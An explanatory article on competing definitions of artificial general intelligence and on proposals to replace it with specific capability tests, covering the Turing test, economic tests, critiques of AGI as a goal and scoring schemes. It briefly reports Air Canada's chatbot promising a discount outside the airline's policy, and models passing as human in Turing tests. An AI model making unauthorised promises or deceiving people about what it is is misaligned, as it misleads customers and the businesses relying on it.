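# Replacing artificial general intelligence with capability tests as the target for AI

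## What does AGI mean as a target, and what could take its place?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive work. "General" distinguishes it from narrow AI such as Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could only play chess. Many researchers and companies treat AGI as the target of their field, and try to achieve it, measure progress towards it, or predict when it will arrive. But they have never agreed on a test for it, and their definitions differ on how many kinds of work the AI must do, how well it must do them, and which people it must match.

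Some critics would replace AGI with capability tests as the target for AI. Each test sets a task and a rule for deciding whether, or how well, an AI system has done it. The best-known proposal is the Modern Turing Test from Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million.

### Competing definitions

The most influential definition of AGI comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter doesn't specify how to measure "most", which could be by jobs, hours or wages.

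*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and visual processing, following a model that psychologists built from a century of human ability tests. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and only a score of 100% qualifies as AGI. The definition excludes physical skills, and it excludes economic value because a narrow technology such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

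*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for RAND, a US policy research organisation, includes two more definitions. "High-level machine intelligence", a term from expert surveys, is AI that does at least as well as a typical human in most professions. "Top-human-expert-dominating AI" must match or exceed the best professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills.

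A hypothetical AI system works on a computer for days without supervision. It outperforms people in jobs that earn 55 percent of all wages, but these are well-paid desk jobs and make up only 40 percent of professions. It never learns anything permanently and relies instead on long notes that it rereads every morning. The best few practitioners in each profession still outperform it.

| Definition | Comparison group | Is the imagined system AGI? |
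|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | People who do the work now | Yes, if "most" goes by wages |
| High-level machine intelligence | A typical human in each profession | No: it covers 40 percent of professions |
| Educated adult | A well-educated adult | No: it gets no marks for storing long-term memories, so 90 percent at best |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | The best professionals | No: the best still beat it |

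If the system instead had a lasting memory but no professional know-how, like a bright, well-read graduate without a trade, it could meet the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues but fail the charter's.

The dispute is partly about words, but also about whether gaps in a system's abilities matter if it gets the work done. Hendrycks and colleagues call tricks like the morning notes "capability contortions" and expect them to fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that a serious weakness in any one of ten mental faculties will probably block some real-world tasks that most people can do. An employer whose system delivers the work might not care about such gaps. On claims that AGI is already here, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems researchers scored in 2025 do not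 meet the standard of an educated adult, because that standard requires the full profile of abilities and theirs was uneven.

Even the word "human" is unclear in definitions of AGI. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, compared the definitions that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft use and found that in each, "human" could mean the best person at a task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody. Unsurprisingly, in 2026 some people said AGI had arrived while others, looking at much the same systems, denied it.

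### Four jobs for a target

How much this vagueness hurts depends on what people want the target for. One use is to direct research by giving scattered groups a shared goal. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) thought the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results was the greatest impediment to their field. A loose definition is tolerable for this use, since researchers can work in the same direction without agreeing on exactly what would count as AGI. OpenAI still gives AGI as its mission, though its emphasis has shifted. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) used the term only twice and gave most of the space to access, prosperity and resilience.

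Anyone who says that a new model is closer to AGI than the last one needs a scale that covers enough kinds of work to count as "general". *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) argues for definitions that researchers can turn into measurements, partly to compare models and partly to give regulators clear criteria.

Forecasting needs an event that either has or has not happened by a given date. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2047, and the median for full automation of labour was 69 years later, in 2116. A newspaper could report either one as the date of AGI. Some of the gap may reflect the time between an ability existing and firms using it. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be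 right.

Forecasting platforms make questions about AGI answerable by writing out criteria. The discussion *Barnettian AGI* includes the criteria for one question on the platform Metaculus, quoted by the person who wrote it. They specify what counts as a Turing test, who takes part, what instructions the judges receive, and when a test qualifies as "long". Sarma and colleagues point out that written criteria narrow the target, and narrower targets are easier to meet, so the platforms' dates are probably earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

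The last job of AGI as a target is to trigger decisions, and here vagueness can cost money. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI before it did. It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. It is hard to hold OpenAI to that promise because the trigger depends on a forecast of an event with no agreed description. Altman's 2026 principles set no such trigger; he wrote only that he expects periods of collaboration with governments and other AGI efforts. AGI also entered the contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft, where, according to Fletcher and Khan, declaring it would affect Microsoft's rights to the technology. Leaked documents put the threshold at $100 billion in profit. Fletcher and Khan suspect that such a threshold rewards delay and ambiguity, since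 the declaration changes who gets paid even if the technology stays the same.

A test can replace AGI for one of these purposes and be useless for another. Replacement has gone furthest in decisions about safety. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that call for stronger safeguards when a model shows a specific dangerous capability, in cyberattack or biology for example, whether or not anyone would call the model general. Sarma and colleagues argue for this approach because such capabilities may well arrive before AGI, however it is defined. But hardly anyone would adopt "can help to make a pathogen" as a research goal or use it to measure general progress. The $100 billion threshold has the opposite fault to the charter's. Accountants could more or less determine whether it had been met, but meeting it would be weak evidence of intelligence.

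### What a capability test needs

A usable test has five parts. The task is what the system has to achieve. The conditions are what it may use, such as time, tools, instructions and human help. The scoring rule is how testers score its performance, and the comparison group, usually people of a stated skill level, helps them interpret that score. The pass mark is the score at which testers will conclude that the system has the capability. A pass mark is optional if the test only tracks progress, but necessary if the test will be used to settle a forecast or a contract.

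Many famous descriptions of AGI name tasks but give no further detail. In a 1970 passage quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", without saying how much Shakespeare or whose car. Adams and colleagues warned that unless researchers specify the agent, its tasks and its environment, they may produce a convincing demonstration that nobody else can repeat or compare with other results.

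### The imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing made the first well-known attempt to replace a definition with a test. In 1950 he set aside the question of whether machines can think and proposed an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a hidden man and woman and tries to work out which is the woman, while the man pretends to be a woman. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator guesses wrong as often as before. In most later versions, a judge only has to tell a human from a machine.

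Turing predicted that around the year 2000, the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. People often cite this as the pass mark for his test, but *Who are you?* (2026) notes that it was a separate prediction and never the criterion. Others set their own pass marks. To win the $100,000 Loebner Prize, a program would have had to fool half the judges during 30 minutes of conversation that included sound and images, according to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013).

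The fullest modern version is in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), and it has all five parts. The task was to pass for human in a text chat. Each interrogator talked for five minutes to a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose which one was human. The score was the share of games in which the interrogator chose the AI system as the human, and the comparison group was the people in those same games. The natural pass mark was 50 percent, where interrogators choose the AI system as often as the person. With instructions to play a particular human character, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 73 percent and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 scored 56 percent.

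However, UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* reports that the two models fell to 36 and 38 percent without the character instructions. Bergen interprets this to mean that the models can appear human but are less able to work out for themselves how to do it.

Temtsin (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, disputed that any model had passed the Turing test. When he ran Turing's three-player game with GPT-4 and no time limit, only one participant mistook the model for a person, and participants needed more than five minutes to decide. He suggested that models had succeeded in other studies because the time limits were short. That objection is now weaker, because the version of Jones and Bergen's study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026 includes a replication with 15-minute conversations, and the study used a newer model than Temtsin's.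 On the usual reading of the test, a model given suitable instructions passes.

The more damaging complaint about the Turing test is that passing it means little. At a Royal Society meeting in October 2025 for the 75th anniversary of Turing's paper, speakers from several disciplines agreed that the test should be retired, according to *Why It’s Time to Sunset the Turing Test* in Communications of the ACM. The computer scientist Wendy Hall said that Turing had overestimated people, who are very easy to fool. Jones and Bergen's control condition supports her. Interrogators took ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches keywords to canned replies, for the human in 23 percent of games, and GPT-4o in 21 percent. GPT-4o is far more capable than ELIZA at almost any cognitive task, so the score does not track general ability. Bergen now thinks that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and observes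 that the winning models won by making the kinds of mistakes people make.

### Jobs, coffee and college

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed testing AI on work instead of conversation. AI passes his employment test when it can do the jobs that people do for pay, whether or not those jobs are actually automated. The sample jobs in his lecture slides include convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, so the test covers physical as well as mental work. Nilsson argued for general systems that could learn a job by being taught, as people do, rather than a separate machine for each job.

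Nilsson's employment test has a clear task and an obvious link to things people care about, but he left the scoring open. MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, suggested listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. It conceded that probably no single human could pass a long list of them, which again raises the problem of choosing a comparison group. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, has proposed a more recent variant, the "Economic Turing Test". An AI passes if it does a job and the employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. "Transformative AI", the term he prefers to AGI, arrives when AI can do this for half of all jobs weighted by money. Fletcher and Khan trace the idea to OpenAI's charter, but it is at least as close to Nilsson's test.

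The coffee test narrows Nilsson's idea to one chore. It grew out of a 2007 interview in which Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the conditions Adams and colleagues worked out, the robot starts at the front door of a household with no connection to its builders. It has to get itself invited in, find the kitchen and the supplies, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. The robot is compared with a ten-year-old who, after a week's practice, could do the same in the vast majority of homes. Adams and colleagues gave no number of houses and no time limit, so their version of the test lacks a pass mark.

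Ben Goertzel, a co-author of that paper, also proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot enrols at a university, takes classes as people do, and earns its degree. The test takes nearly everything from an existing institution, including the examiners and the pass mark. Ernest Davis, writing for the OECD, points out that the designers of human exams assume everyone who sits them shares the basic features of human intelligence, and the robot test inherits that assumption. A student who passes a chemistry exam can almost certainly also remember last week and count the chairs in the room, but a machine that passes may be unable to do either.

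Chess is the standard example of that mistake. In 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect, although they allowed that some special trick might do the job instead, as it later did. MIRI adds the example of driverless cars, which an AI researcher of the 1960s might have taken as proof of general intelligence, but which Google got working in part by mapping the roads in fine detail beforehand. Adams and colleagues worried that a set of specialised programs, with a switch to choose between them, would pass even a long list of tasks. They proposed using a few dozen related tasks, each fairly broad, and drawing the setting from a wide class, so that the builders know the system will face a preschool or a textbook, but not which preschool or which textbook.

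## Why do some researchers want to drop AGI as the target?

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AGI should not be a "north-star goal", a single distant aim that guides a whole field. The paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning and has sixteen authors from universities, companies and non-profits. They don't claim that AGI is impossible or far away. They describe six traps that keep researchers from choosing good goals, and claim that talk of AGI makes all six worse.

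### The six traps

People fall into the "illusion of consensus" when they use the same word and assume they have the same goal. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) gives an example from a conversation between the journalist Ezra Klein and Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI. They first described AGI as "basically anything a human being could do behind a computer", then as "extraordinarily capable A.I. systems", and finally as systems that can replace people in cognitively demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the last description also fits calculators.

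The same vagueness leads to "supercharging bad science". If nobody has said what would count against progress towards AGI, researchers can treat almost any result as evidence for it. In one case, researchers took a model's ability to link specific objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination", a term from human psychology. AGI research also tends to blur engineering, which has to show that a system works, with science, which has to show that it works for the reason proposed. Salvaggio compares this to treating a bridge that bears weight as confirmation that bridges understand gravity.

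"Presuming value-neutrality" means treating a choice about what matters as a purely technical question. The paper's example is "universal intelligence", a formal measure of how well an agent achieves goals across many environments. The formula leaves out whether the goals are worth achieving, and that omission is itself a choice about what to value.

In a "goal lottery", luck or incentives determine the goal far more than merit does. The name comes from the "hardware lottery", the theory that neural networks revived in the 2010s largely because suitable chips happened to be available. The field had neglected neural networks for decades, for reasons that turned out to be wrong, while industry favored expert systems, programs that apply rules written by people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues see two goal lotteries now, in OpenAI's definition of AGI by economic value and in the race for top scores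 on popular benchmarks, which brings researchers money and reputation even though the scores poorly predict how a model will perform in use.

The term "generality debt" is modelled on "technical debt", which programmers use for shortcuts that take more work to fix later. Developers incur it when they promise a system that can do anything, because the promise lets them put off deciding what the system should do and how to test it. The paper lists eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, including variety of tasks, variety of data, and success on material the model did not see in training. Most papers on the subject don't say which they mean. Salvaggio sees the same habit of putting off decisions, on a larger scale, in people who defend AI's rising energy use in the hope that AGI will solve climate change.

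The last trap, "normalized exclusion", is letting a small group set the goals for a technology that is supposed to affect everyone. Salvaggio notes that labour unions have had little say in AGI, though most of its advocates expect it to transform work. The cost of computing shuts out even leading universities. In an interview with Hendrix (2025), *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, co-author Margaret Mitchell said that people who believe in AGI get to work on it, while people who question it aren't invited.

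Borhane Blili-Hamelin acknowledged in the same interview that the problems behind the bad-science trap all exist without AGI. The paper claims only that AGI aggravates them. It supports this with examples and does not compare research that aims at AGI with other AI research, so how much harm the term adds is a matter of judgement. The argument is strongest for the illusion of consensus and generality debt, where the term's vagueness is directly harmful. It is weaker for benchmark chasing, because researchers would have just as much incentive to do it if nobody mentioned AGI.

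### Many goals instead of one

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three recommendations. The first, specificity, is that researchers should state their scientific, engineering and social goals precisely enough for others to judge whether they are worthwhile. In the interview, Mitchell gave policymakers a practical version of this advice, which was to ask what the technology is supposed to be useful for and what its makers would have to demonstrate for each use.

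The second is pluralism, which means pursuing many goals in many ways. For example, the field could spread its computing power across different approaches instead of putting most of it into AGI. The third is inclusion. End users, experts from other fields, the workers who label training data, and people affected by AI should all help choose the goals.

The paper does not propose a new test to replace AGI, because any single replacement, however precise, would go against its call for pluralism. It also rejects the milder option of keeping AGI as the target and defining it better. It argues that people usually adopt AGI because they want one unifying vision, and that the words "general" and "intelligence" will attract hype however carefully somebody defines them.

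Some researchers who want to drop AGI suggest "the support and benefit of human beings" as a replacement if the field insists on an overarching goal. This is at least as vague as AGI, and people disagree about it at least as much. These researchers reply that there are well-established ways to check whether a technology meets people's needs. But those methods work for a particular product and group of users, so the field would still have to rely on specific goals.

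### Testing for one job at a time

Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, use a chatbot's error to show what specific goals could mean for testing. Air Canada's customer service chatbot promised a customer a bereavement discount that the airline's policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal made the airline pay. Saxon and colleagues presume that the chatbot ran on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which did very well on general benchmarks at the time. No general score for rule-following or common sense would have predicted the error, though afterwards one could call it a failure of either.

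The airline could have tested for it, though. Somebody who knows the job writes down the limits, such as never promising a discount outside the policy. A second language model then plays a series of difficult customers, such as a child playing a prank, a stranded traveller in a panic, or a trickster after a big discount. Fixed rules decide whether each of the chatbot's replies stays within the policy. Because the conversations are new each time, the chatbot can't pass by memorising answers. Saxon and colleagues want all tests to be like this: "constrained" to a task whose limits an expert can state, "dynamic" in generating fresh cases, and "plug-and-play", so that customers can run them with their own models and rules.

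Such tests avoid the problem that Davis saw in exams, which a machine may pass without the abilities a person would need. Exams then lack construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A company that wants a customer service agent needs to know whether the system will follow company policy, not whether it "reasons". Saxon and colleagues suspect that most people care about AGI because it promises drop-in replacements for people in specific jobs. If so, they ask, "why not measure it directly?"

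One objection to narrow tests is that there are very many jobs to cover. Saxon and colleagues wonder whether any collection of such tests would be large enough to satisfy critics. They also admit that even dynamic tests become less useful over time, because developers can exploit quirks of the simulation, and that researchers get little credit for building careful ones. Narrow tests suit a buyer who has one use in mind, but they are much less helpful to a forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do most work, since passing a hundred of them is little evidence that AI can do the next job.

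### The values inside a test

Even a precise test depends on someone's view of what matters. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that every definition of AGI does too. Intelligence, like health, is what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling a behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to choose which behaviours to approve of.

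Defining AGI requires judgments about which abilities matter, though these can look like technical choices. *Levels of AGI* leaves out physical tasks, while the coffee test consists of one, and physical tasks are no harder to measure than mental ones. In 2023, two prominent researchers declared that language models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI. Those models were unreliable at arithmetic and facts, so the claim implied that these were less important. Researchers also choose what to compare AI with. Most tests use individual people, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom has used the combined problem-solving ability of all humanity.

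*Unsocial Intelligence* applies the same criticism to economic tests. OpenAI's charter, Suleyman's $1 million test and Nilsson's employment test all centre on economic value. An AI system would earn nothing on Suleyman's test by caring for a sick parent at home, however hard that was to do well. The three authors also object to treating intelligence purely as skill at reaching a given goal, because this leaves out the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing. An agent that turned down a profitable but harmful product would get no credit under a test that counts only money.

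Even wanting a common measure involves values. The paper draws on sociologists who found that once institutions organise work and money around a standard, people take the standard for granted and it begins to shape what it measures, as with university rankings. A standard test of AI could shape research in the same way.

Nobody can define intelligence without making value choices, so these researchers don't regard such choices as a flaw. They want more people to help make them, for instance through citizens' assemblies, with experts still involved. They doubt that publishing the reasons for a definition is enough, because most people affected by it lack the technical knowledge to propose an alternative.

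### Would a single economic test avoid the traps?

If the field replaced AGI with one economic test, either Suleyman's $1 million test or a fixed list of paid jobs that a system has to do, the change would not affect all six traps in the same way.

| Trap | Effect of the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | Mostly removed | Given a written pass mark, people can agree on whether a system passed, even if they dispute what it means |
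| Supercharging bad science | Partly removed | A claim to have passed can be proved false, but a pass doesn't show whether skill, luck or an easy market was responsible |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Kept | A sum of money looks objective, which hides the decision to count only paid work |
| Goal lottery | Worse | Companies profit from passing, whether or not the goal has scientific or social merit |
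| Generality debt | Removed for named jobs, kept for the $1 million | A job description says what the system should do, while "make money" leaves it open |
| Normalized exclusion | Kept | Whoever writes the test sets the goal for everyone else |

The goal lottery is the biggest problem for anyone who wants to combine this critique of AGI with an economic test. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give two main examples of this trap: defining AGI by economic value and pursuing benchmark scores. A benchmark that measures how much money an AI makes would combine the two.

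Capability tests do not entirely remove the illusion of consensus, because people can evidently agree on the numbers in a test and still disagree about what it measures. Salvaggio, for example, lists the $1 million test as Suleyman's definition of AGI, beside the Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", although Suleyman meant it for a stage before AGI.

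A job-based test could reduce the exclusion if people who do the job helped write it, much as Saxon and colleagues want experts in each field to set the limits. Many such tests, written by different groups for different purposes, would fit the three recommendations far better than any single test, but they would not give forecasters one event whose date they could predict.

### How many researchers agree?

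Salvaggio cites a poll as a sign that most experts share the paper's priorities. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed its community for a report on the future of the field and got 475 responses. According to *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), 77 percent prioritized designing systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile over the direct pursuit of AGI", and 23 percent preferred the direct pursuit.

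About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. The questions on reasoning were answered by 55 percent, and those on robots and other embodied AI by 31 percent. The 77 percent figure may therefore be based on far fewer than 475 people, and they may have been the ones most interested in AGI.

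The wording of the AAAI question matters more than the sample, because someone who hopes for AGI but wants it built carefully could easily choose the first option. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar position, calling its argument "not anti-AGI" but "anti-shortcut". It argues that pursuing AGI directly is premature because the abilities it would rest on are not yet in place. The AAAI result is also not evidence about capability tests, since neither option mentioned them. Most of those who answered put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits first, which is a much weaker position than wanting to drop AGI.

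Hype is a central concern of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, but it does not seem to be most researchers' main worry. In 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers to give their biggest worry about AI. About 5 percent of the answers were about hype, half as many as were about malicious use. Because the question allowed only one answer, it missed any lesser worries.

### The case for keeping a shared goal

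One argument for keeping AGI as the target is that a shared goal helps scattered groups work together, as Adams and colleagues hoped in 2012. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong agreement may be crucial for collective action on climate change, but write that researchers shouldn't assume they always need it. AI does look different from climate change in this respect, because one laboratory can make progress whatever the others are aiming at, while cutting emissions only works if most countries do it.

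Others say that AGI inspires ambitious science. Salvaggio answers that the world has plenty of ambitious problems. That is true, but a list of separate problems might not give specialists in language, vision and robotics the same reason to learn from one another.

A vague goal also leaves room for different methods, which a precise test may not. If everyone were competing for the same $1 million prize, they might well converge on whichever method won it first. Fletcher and Khan find that research definitions of AGI, unlike most of those from companies, specify what to measure and which failures matter. Researchers with different definitions therefore build different kinds of system. Fletcher and Khan would treat AGI as a "contested research space" rather than a milestone that a winning company can declare, which would allow some pluralism under a single name.

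A concept can also be useful while people argue about it. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described "essentially contested concepts", which people keep using without ever settling what they mean. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that privacy is one, and that the disagreement is healthy because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. They say much the same about fairness, where researchers now widely recognise that their mathematical definitions conflict. They object to AGI because people so often talk as if they agreed on what it means. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues instead that rival parties know the term is contested and use this to their own advantage.

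If concealment is the problem, an easier remedy than giving up AGI is for anyone who uses the term to say which definition they mean. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that better accounts of AGI might ease the traps, and Blili-Hamelin told Hendrix that many existing accounts were surprisingly thoughtful. Stating a definition would help most among researchers, who can check each other's claims and have some reason to do so. It would help less in company announcements and political speeches, where the speaker often gains from leaving the term vague.

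Some researchers who reject AGI as the target would replace it with another single goal. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) considers the objection that a loosely defined goal can still guide research, and replies that wording is extremely important when it sets the end goal of an entire field. It argues that a useful goal leads to clear subgoals and has a clear measure of progress. The paper also argues that human abilities aren't truly general, so copying them is too narrow an aim, and proposes "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead. This would satisfy the call for specificity at best, since the field would still be pursuing a single goal.

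## Can AGI be made measurable instead of being replaced?

The vagueness of AGI is a reason to give up the term only if nobody can define it better, and there are good reasons to try. Anyone who wants to know whether AI can do most of what people do has to measure many abilities, and a single task isn't enough for that. Chess needed far less general ability than researchers had expected, and the same might turn out to be true of making $1 million. OpenAI also uses the term in its mission and in contracts, so somebody will have to decide what it means even if researchers stop using it.

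### From levels to a score

In 2023, Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* replaced the yes-or-no question of whether an AI is AGI with two scales, generality and capability. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* explains them with an imagined list of all possible tasks. Generality is how many of the tasks an AI can do, and capability is how well it does each one. Deep Blue was narrow and strong, while the early language model GPT-2 was perhaps general and weak. The DeepMind researchers set five levels of capability, "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" and "superhuman", tied them to percentiles of human performance, and graded autonomy separately. They rated the leading language models of the time as "emerging AGI" and thought that the next level, "competent AGI", matched most earlier ideas of AGI. They described what a good set of tests would look like but left others to build it.

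In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues came much closer to an actual exam by adapting the tests psychologists use on people. Their standard is a well-educated adult. For each of their ten domains, the table gives an example and the points out of ten that they awarded to two OpenAI models.

| Domain | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete | 8 | 9 |
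| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability for several dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip to three cities around flights and a meeting | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a short list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Summarise the ending of a novel draft seen yesterday | 0 | 0 |
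| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's ten points are split among several narrower abilities. In reasoning, for instance, induction is worth four points, deduction and understanding other people's beliefs are worth two each, and adapting to an unstated rule and planning are worth one each. GPT-5 scored seven, with full marks for deduction, understanding beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and none for adapting.

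Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but set no official questions, and anyone can then test a system with the best materials available and publish an estimate. They advise graders to reword questions or use similar new ones, in case a company has trained its model on the originals. This makes the test hard to cheat on, but two careful graders may reach different totals.

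The weights matter even more than the grader. GPT-5 would have scored 97 percent (29 out of 30) if only knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted, and 27 percent (8 out of 30) if only the three kinds of memory did. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but they accept that other choices could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system that scored 90 percent overall but zero for storing memories would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores. Separate scores help researchers decide what to work on next, but a contract or a forecast still needs a single pass mark.

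The definition leaves out economic value partly because it is meant to measure the abilities of a mind rather than specialised professional know-how. The score isn't expected to predict directly how much work AI will automate. A separate term, "replacement AI", describes AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Replacement AI could arrive before or after AGI, so an economist worried about jobs would need a different measure even if everyone adopted this definition.

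### Which definitions could settle an argument?

In June 2026, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* offered a way to compare definitions instead of adding another. It treats each one as a possible public standard and asks whether independent judges could use it to decide if a system is AGI. There are five criteria:

- **Testability:** could the definition become a test on whose result competent people would agree?
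- **Generality:** does it require breadth that a claimant can't narrow after seeing the results?
- **Autonomy:** does it say whether the system has to set its own goals, or whether responding to prompts is enough?
- **Comparison:** does it say exactly which people, or what other standard, the system has to match?
- **Stability:** will the same rule mean the same thing in a few years?

The framework rates a definition high, partial or low on each criterion. It gives no overall score, because a total would hide the disagreements the framework is supposed to expose. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies the verdict, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules.

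| Kind of definition | Example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | "Better than people at most cognitive tasks" | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels | *Levels of AGI* | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Psychological testing | Hendrycks and colleagues | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
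| Learning new skills | The ARC-AGI puzzles | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns skills it was not prepared for. A sixth position, that a shared definition is neither possible nor desirable, has a low rating for testability and no ratings for the other criteria.

No definition rates high on every criterion, and the loosest ones most easily support a claim that AGI has arrived. The paper applies the definitions to the claim that AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, only a task-performance definition could confirm this, and whoever makes the claim would choose the tasks.

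The paper objects to economic definitions because "economic value is not a cognitive property". A firm may replace a worker with a machine only because the machine is cheap, and a machine may match people at things nobody pays for. This is a good objection to using money to measure intelligence, but a much weaker one to replacing AGI with an economic test, since someone who wants to do that may not care about measuring cognition. The paper accepts that economic measures may be suitable for forecasting effects on jobs. Suleyman's $1 million test would probably rate high on testability by the paper's criteria, but low on generality because it sets only one task.

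These ratings are the judgement of one researcher, who also chose and grouped the definitions. He says that independent raters still need to try the method. The ratings also depend on what a definition is for. He points out that false alarms could be acceptable in a definition meant to trigger safety measures early, but not in one used for a public verdict. The psychological tests rate highly for testability but still have the problem that Davis saw in exams, which is that their designers had only people in mind.

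### Ten tasks and a bet

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, is a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*. Ten months before it appeared, he had taken a middle course between defining AGI and replacing it. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten varied tasks by the end of that year. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that it would. They agreed that eight would be "strong evidence" for the "general" in AGI. The tasks are:

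1. Follow a new film, know when to laugh, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Answer questions about new novels that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries, of New York Times quality, without made-up facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
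6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, without just joining existing libraries together.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays, again with little or no human help.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

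Of the ten tasks in the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, four are things ordinary adults might be expected to do, two need an expert, and four would challenge the best people alive. Using a separate system for each task would not count, though some tailoring is allowed. The suggested budget per task is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A panel of judges decides, with broad discretion, and a task can count if it is feasible even if nobody has done it. Brundage staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, which at face value means he was at least 91 percent sure of winning. Forecasters gave him a 17 percent chance in January 2025, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

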